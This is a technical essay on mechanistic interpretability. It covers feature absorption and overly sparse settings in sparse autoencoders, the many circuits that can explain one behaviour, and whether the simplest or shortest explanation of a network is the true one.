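Trying to recover a small network's weights from data it produced, by training a larger network with a sparsity penalty, is a nonlinear version of compressed sensing. Results so far are discouraging. In the linear case, restricted isometry guarantees recovery. Blumensath (2013) extended such a guarantee to nonlinear functions that meet a similar condition on how their output responds to small parameter changes. In the networks that Barth and von Petersenn tested, the smallest responses were several orders of magnitude too weak for the guarantee to apply.

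They do have a positive result for multilayer perceptrons with tanh activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU. It builds on a theorem of Fefferman and Markel (1993), which assumes that all weights and biases are nonzero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that ratios between certain weights aren't simple fractions. Under these conditions, two networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign changes that cancel out. With unlimited data, the best solution must therefore match the original network except for these differences.

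This theorem is weaker than the linear guarantees because it concerns the global minimum of a non-convex problem and gives no efficient way to find it. It also requires all weights to be nonzero, which excludes networks with missing connections, so it covers sparsity only in the sense of having fewer neurons.

In Barth and von Petersenn's experiments, a small "teacher" network with hidden layers of 5 and 8 neurons generated 300 noisy examples. A "student" with two hidden layers of 25 neurons learned from these examples with a penalty that approximated the L0 count. A moderate penalty improved the student's predictions on new data. But the students that predicted best had more connections than the teacher, and a penalty strong enough to make them as sparse as the teacher worsened their predictions. The students' weights also looked quite different from the teacher's, even after the researchers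 corrected for neuron order and sign.

Barth and von Petersenn then made recovery easier by starting students almost exactly at the teacher's weights, with the same architecture, noise-free data and no sparsity penalty. The distance between the student's and teacher's weights fell and then rose, while the student's predictions kept improving. They call this a rebound and take it as evidence of fundamental limits on recovery. This evidence is weaker than they suggest because they rescaled the distance curves to lie between 0 and 1, so the plots don't show how far the students moved. The students that started from random weights are better evidence that accurate predictions don't imply recovery.

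Circuit search is easier in one respect, because researchers already know the network's weights and only have to choose which parts to keep. The negative results matter more for attempts to explain a dense model by training a sparse one to imitate it, because the sparse model could make the same predictions in a different way. Gao and colleagues' maps between the two models' internal activations are meant to prevent this by requiring the models to correspond at each layer as well as in their outputs.

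## Is the sparsest explanation the right one?

Researchers can miss the sparsest explanation because the search is hard or the encoder is poor. Better solvers reduce these misses, but they don't help when the sparsest explanation is itself false.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a false dictionary that scores better than the true one. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose that feature c is active only when p is. For example, p could represent "starts with S" and c the word "short". The activation is then p for other words that start with S, and p + c for "short". The true dictionary has the columns p and c. Compare it with a dictionary whose columns are p and q = (p + c)/√2:

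| | True dictionary: p and c | False dictionary: p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Code for p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for p + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| L0 count for p + c | 2 | 1 |
| L1 norm for p + c | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Each has linearly independent columns, so every activation has only one code in each dictionary, and a solver can't return a wrong one. An exact search over dictionaries would still choose the false one, by either measure. No dictionary can do better, because with unit-length columns the L1 norm of a code is at least the length of the activation, which is 1.41 for p + c.

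In the false dictionary, the column p is active for "sun" and "sand" but not for "short". A researcher looking at examples would probably label p "starts with S" and miss the exception. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption", because the column for "short" has absorbed the direction for "starts with S".

Gradient descent can reach the false dictionary without crossing a barrier. If we replace c with the unit-length column in the direction c + δp, the L1 norm of the code for p + c is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for columns of any length, where the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1. The uniqueness theorems for dictionary learning don't apply here, because they assume that features occur in many combinations, and c never occurs without p.

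The false dictionary can have a lower average L1 norm than the true one even if the parent feature p is sometimes absent when the child c is present. It can write c alone as √2·q − p, with an L1 norm of 2.41. If c occurs without p in a share s of the inputs that contain c, the average L1 norm over those inputs is 2 − s for the true dictionary and 1.41 + s for the false one. The false dictionary has the lower average until s reaches 29%. An SAE can't use the negative strength, so what it learns has to be a compromise between the two dictionaries. In a toy test by Chanin and colleagues with s = 5%, the parent's column had a strength of 1.00 when the parent was active alone and 0.67 when the child was active too.

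### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption using first letters, which are easy to label. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, and trained a linear probe for each letter. They compared each probe with the SAE column whose encoder direction was closest to it. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

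One SAE, with about 16,000 columns and 59 active features on average, had a column for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. The S column stayed off for "short", while a column for the word "short" activated. The "short" column had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S column's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

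The activations can't settle whether p + c is the network's real feature for "short", because c never appears alone. Interventions suggest that the model uses "starts with S" as a separate direction even for "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" column's contribution, the model became much less likely to name the right first letter. Removing the contribution had no significant effect if they first deleted the S direction from the column.

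They counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, the letter's own columns all stayed off, and one other column aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, had absorbed tokens, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They also trained SAEs on two other models, using an L1 penalty for some and TopK for others, and found absorption in both kinds. Replacing the L1 norm with a limit on the L0 count therefore doesn't solve the problem, which is consistent with the table above.

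These counts are probably too low, because they leave out cases where several columns share the absorbed direction or the letter's own column stays weakly active. The test also stops working after layer 17, when the model has already copied the letter information to another token. A later version by Karvonen and colleagues avoids this limit. It measures each column's contribution to the probe instead of the effect of removing the column, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. Neither version measures how common absorption is for features that are harder to label than first letters.

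### Too few active features

Absorption can happen even when reconstruction is perfect. Another error comes from allowing fewer active features than the activations contain. Suppose two orthogonal features, f and g, are both absent from 90% of inputs. Of the other inputs, a fifth contain both at strength 1, and the rest contain one of them. If a code can use only one column, the true dictionary has a squared error of 1 whenever both features are present, which averages 0.2 over the inputs that contain at least one feature.

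If we tilt each column towards the other by an angle θ, the squared error becomes sin²θ for inputs with one feature and 1 − sin 2θ for inputs with both. For small angles, the error added on single features grows as θ², while the error removed on pairs grows as θ, so some tilt always helps. The best angle here is about 13°, which reduces the average error from 0.2 to 0.153. Each column then has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its own feature and 0.23 with the other.

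Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE trained with too few active features can learn the wrong dictionary. They generated activations from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, whose activity was correlated, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE that allowed 11 active features learned the true dictionary. One that allowed 5 mixed features in every column, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. An SAE that allowed 18 also mixed features in some columns, but many columns were still correct.

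The mixing depends on how features correlate. In a smaller test, each column picked up a positive component of a feature that often occurred with its own feature and a negative component of a feature that seldom did. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started this SAE at the true dictionary but allowed an average of 1.8 active features instead of the correct 2, training moved it away. They also prove that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error when the limit on active features is too low.

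Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. On such a plot, the true dictionary would have a higher error than the mixed one at every limit below 11. A sparser code with a lower error than its rivals can therefore still come from a wrong dictionary. This doesn't show that exact L0 minimisation fails, since the true codes in this test have 11 active features and a code with 5 can't reconstruct the data exactly.

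For a real model, nobody knows the correct number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between dictionary columns, since mixed columns share components. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true value of 11. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 columns on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the similarity rose sharply when the number of active features fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers that used a few SAE features also did best near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

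That conclusion is plausible, but 200 isn't a measurement of how many features the model uses. The similarity curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At 750 active features, some columns seemed active too often and others too rarely, so one number may not suit all of them. The best value also depends on the test. In the earlier study of first letters, columns did best with 25 to 100 active features, depending on the layer.

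### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit search could also return a false answer, or one of several equally good answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits that could explain a network small enough to search completely. The network computed exclusive-or, with two binary inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and found 85 that gave the right output on all the validation data.

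They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron. An interpretation was valid if each neuron's activations separated into a range for 0 and a range for 1 that matched its gate. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A match was perfect if swapping these values between inputs always had the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even intervening on the network didn't single out one algorithm.

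When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In a separate example, one neuron reads the outputs of two others that compute "not both" and "neither". "Neither" implies "not both", so the neuron never receives a combination where only "neither" is true. Méloux and colleagues count "or" and "copy the first input" as different interpretations of this neuron, although they disagree only on that combination. Other interpretations disagree on real inputs because they use different activation thresholds to separate 0 from 1.

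Some of the 85 circuits contain unnecessary neurons, so choosing the smallest would eliminate many of the 85. But that wouldn't settle how to interpret those that remain. In the separate example, one of the 12 sparsest circuits had 24 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Several circuits can tie for smallest, for example when either of two components is enough on its own, so even the strictest grade of minimality that Hadad and colleagues define doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

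### Circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences with the right name. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each chose the right name over the wrong one every time.

This is strong evidence that a faithful circuit needn't be unique, but weaker evidence that the smallest one needn't be. Chen and colleagues found a circuit with three edges, so the two larger ones are far from minimal. They could still find good circuits after excluding any one of those three edges, but this doesn't show that another three-edge circuit exists.

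The two circuits share only 96 edges, but these may also be important to both. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either both circuits depend on the 96 shared edges, or the thousands of edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

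Repeated searches that don't penalize overlap give less extreme results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and ran each search three times. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and edges found with common tokens helped with rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most token-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

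They conclude that the search samples from a set of interchangeable circuits that perform the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. They didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so there could still be some specialisation at those levels.

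The amount of redundancy may depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Counting bits instead of parts

One proposed remedy is to measure an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down, instead of its number of parts. Each part takes more bits to name when the dictionary is larger. Naming 10 active columns out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while naming 8 out of a million takes about 144. The second code has a lower L0 count but a longer description, even before we add the bits needed to describe the larger dictionary. Description length therefore discourages adding a column for every combination of features.

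It can also correct absorption. Suppose that the strengths of p and c vary independently, with p's strength a spread evenly between 1 and 2 and c's strength b between 0 and 1. The false dictionary then needs a strength of a − b on p and √2·b on q. The table gives averages over inputs that contain both features, with strengths recorded to the nearest 0.01 and each strength encoded separately:

| Measure | True dictionary | False dictionary |
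|---|---|---|
| L0 count | 2 | 2 |
| L1 norm | 2 | 1.71 |
| Bits for the strengths | 13.3 | 14.5 |

The two dictionaries have the same L0 count, and the false one has the lower L1 norm. The true dictionary has the shorter description because it records a and b separately, while the false one records a − b, which varies over a wider range. Chanin and colleagues found that training with an L1 penalty still led to partial absorption when the parent's strength varied, as the L1 row predicts.

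This advantage depends on how we write the code. If both strengths are always 1, we only need to encode the support. With p active in 25% of inputs and c in 5%, encoding each column separately takes 1.10 bits per input for the true dictionary and 1.01 for the false one. An encoding that uses the fact that c implies p takes 0.99 bits for either, so neither dictionary has an advantage under the best encoding.

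In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed using description length to choose the width and sparsity of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method works only when the SAEs being compared reconstruct activations about equally well. Changing the number of active features usually changes the reconstruction error, so the method can't determine that number for a dictionary of fixed width.

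Short descriptions can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to follow. They count a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand a phenomenon. This is sensible, but it means the number of bits can't be the only measure of an explanation.

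### Is simplicity evidence of truth?

The best argument for simplicity is that a simple explanation is unlikely to fit by accident. Any 10,000 independent columns can rebuild any activation with 10,000 entries, so a fit that uses all of them is no evidence about the network. By contrast, ten columns can rebuild only a tiny share of the possible activations. If ten columns from a dictionary of 1,000 fit closely, the activation almost certainly has some structure that the dictionary captures.

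In a related argument, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks generalise by learning compact regularities, so an explanation of a network should be compressible too. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting conditions replace a long list of its positions and also predict new ones.

Neither argument shows that the simplest explanation is the true one. The false dictionary in the absorption example fits because the activations have real structure, but it divides that structure incorrectly. Its fit is as unlikely to be an accident as the true dictionary's.

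Simplicity also depends on which terms we treat as basic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue", which applies to things first examined before some date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. "Green" is simpler than "grue" in English, but in a language that starts from "grue" and a matching word "bleen", "green" needs the longer definition. Likewise, the absorbed column's condition, "starts with S, except in 'short'", is awkward in English, but it uses one active column, just like "starts with S".

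Redundancy is another reason to doubt that the sparsest explanation is right. If a network computes an answer by two routes, the smallest circuit that preserves the output leaves one of them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which compares outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations. Searching for the smallest circuit that preserves the output tests only behavioural faithfulness.

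Researchers may not always be able to choose between explanations using evidence. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions from different starting points. But interpretability researchers can intervene on any part of a network, and some of the competing explanations would predict different results. It is therefore reasonable to use simplicity to pick which explanation to test next, without relying on it to determine which one is true.

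### Useful without being unique

Researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Chen and colleagues likewise think the circuits they found are meaningful, as long as nobody presents one as the only mechanism. For example, the weight-sparse transformer's bracket circuit led to a correct prediction about very long lists, and that prediction would be just as useful if another circuit had led to it too.

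How well this reply works depends on what the circuit is used for. One faithful circuit is enough to show that a few components can produce a behaviour. But to remove the behaviour, a researcher has to disable every route that produces it, so finding one small circuit can give false confidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which identifies stable parts but could miss a route that the search rarely finds.

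False dictionaries are harder to excuse on practical grounds, because they can reconstruct every activation and still fail at the task the researcher wanted them for. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes SAE features unreliable for detecting bias or deception, because a feature that seems to track the behaviour can stay off in some cases with no obvious pattern. Steering with a mixed column also changes several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occurred in training.
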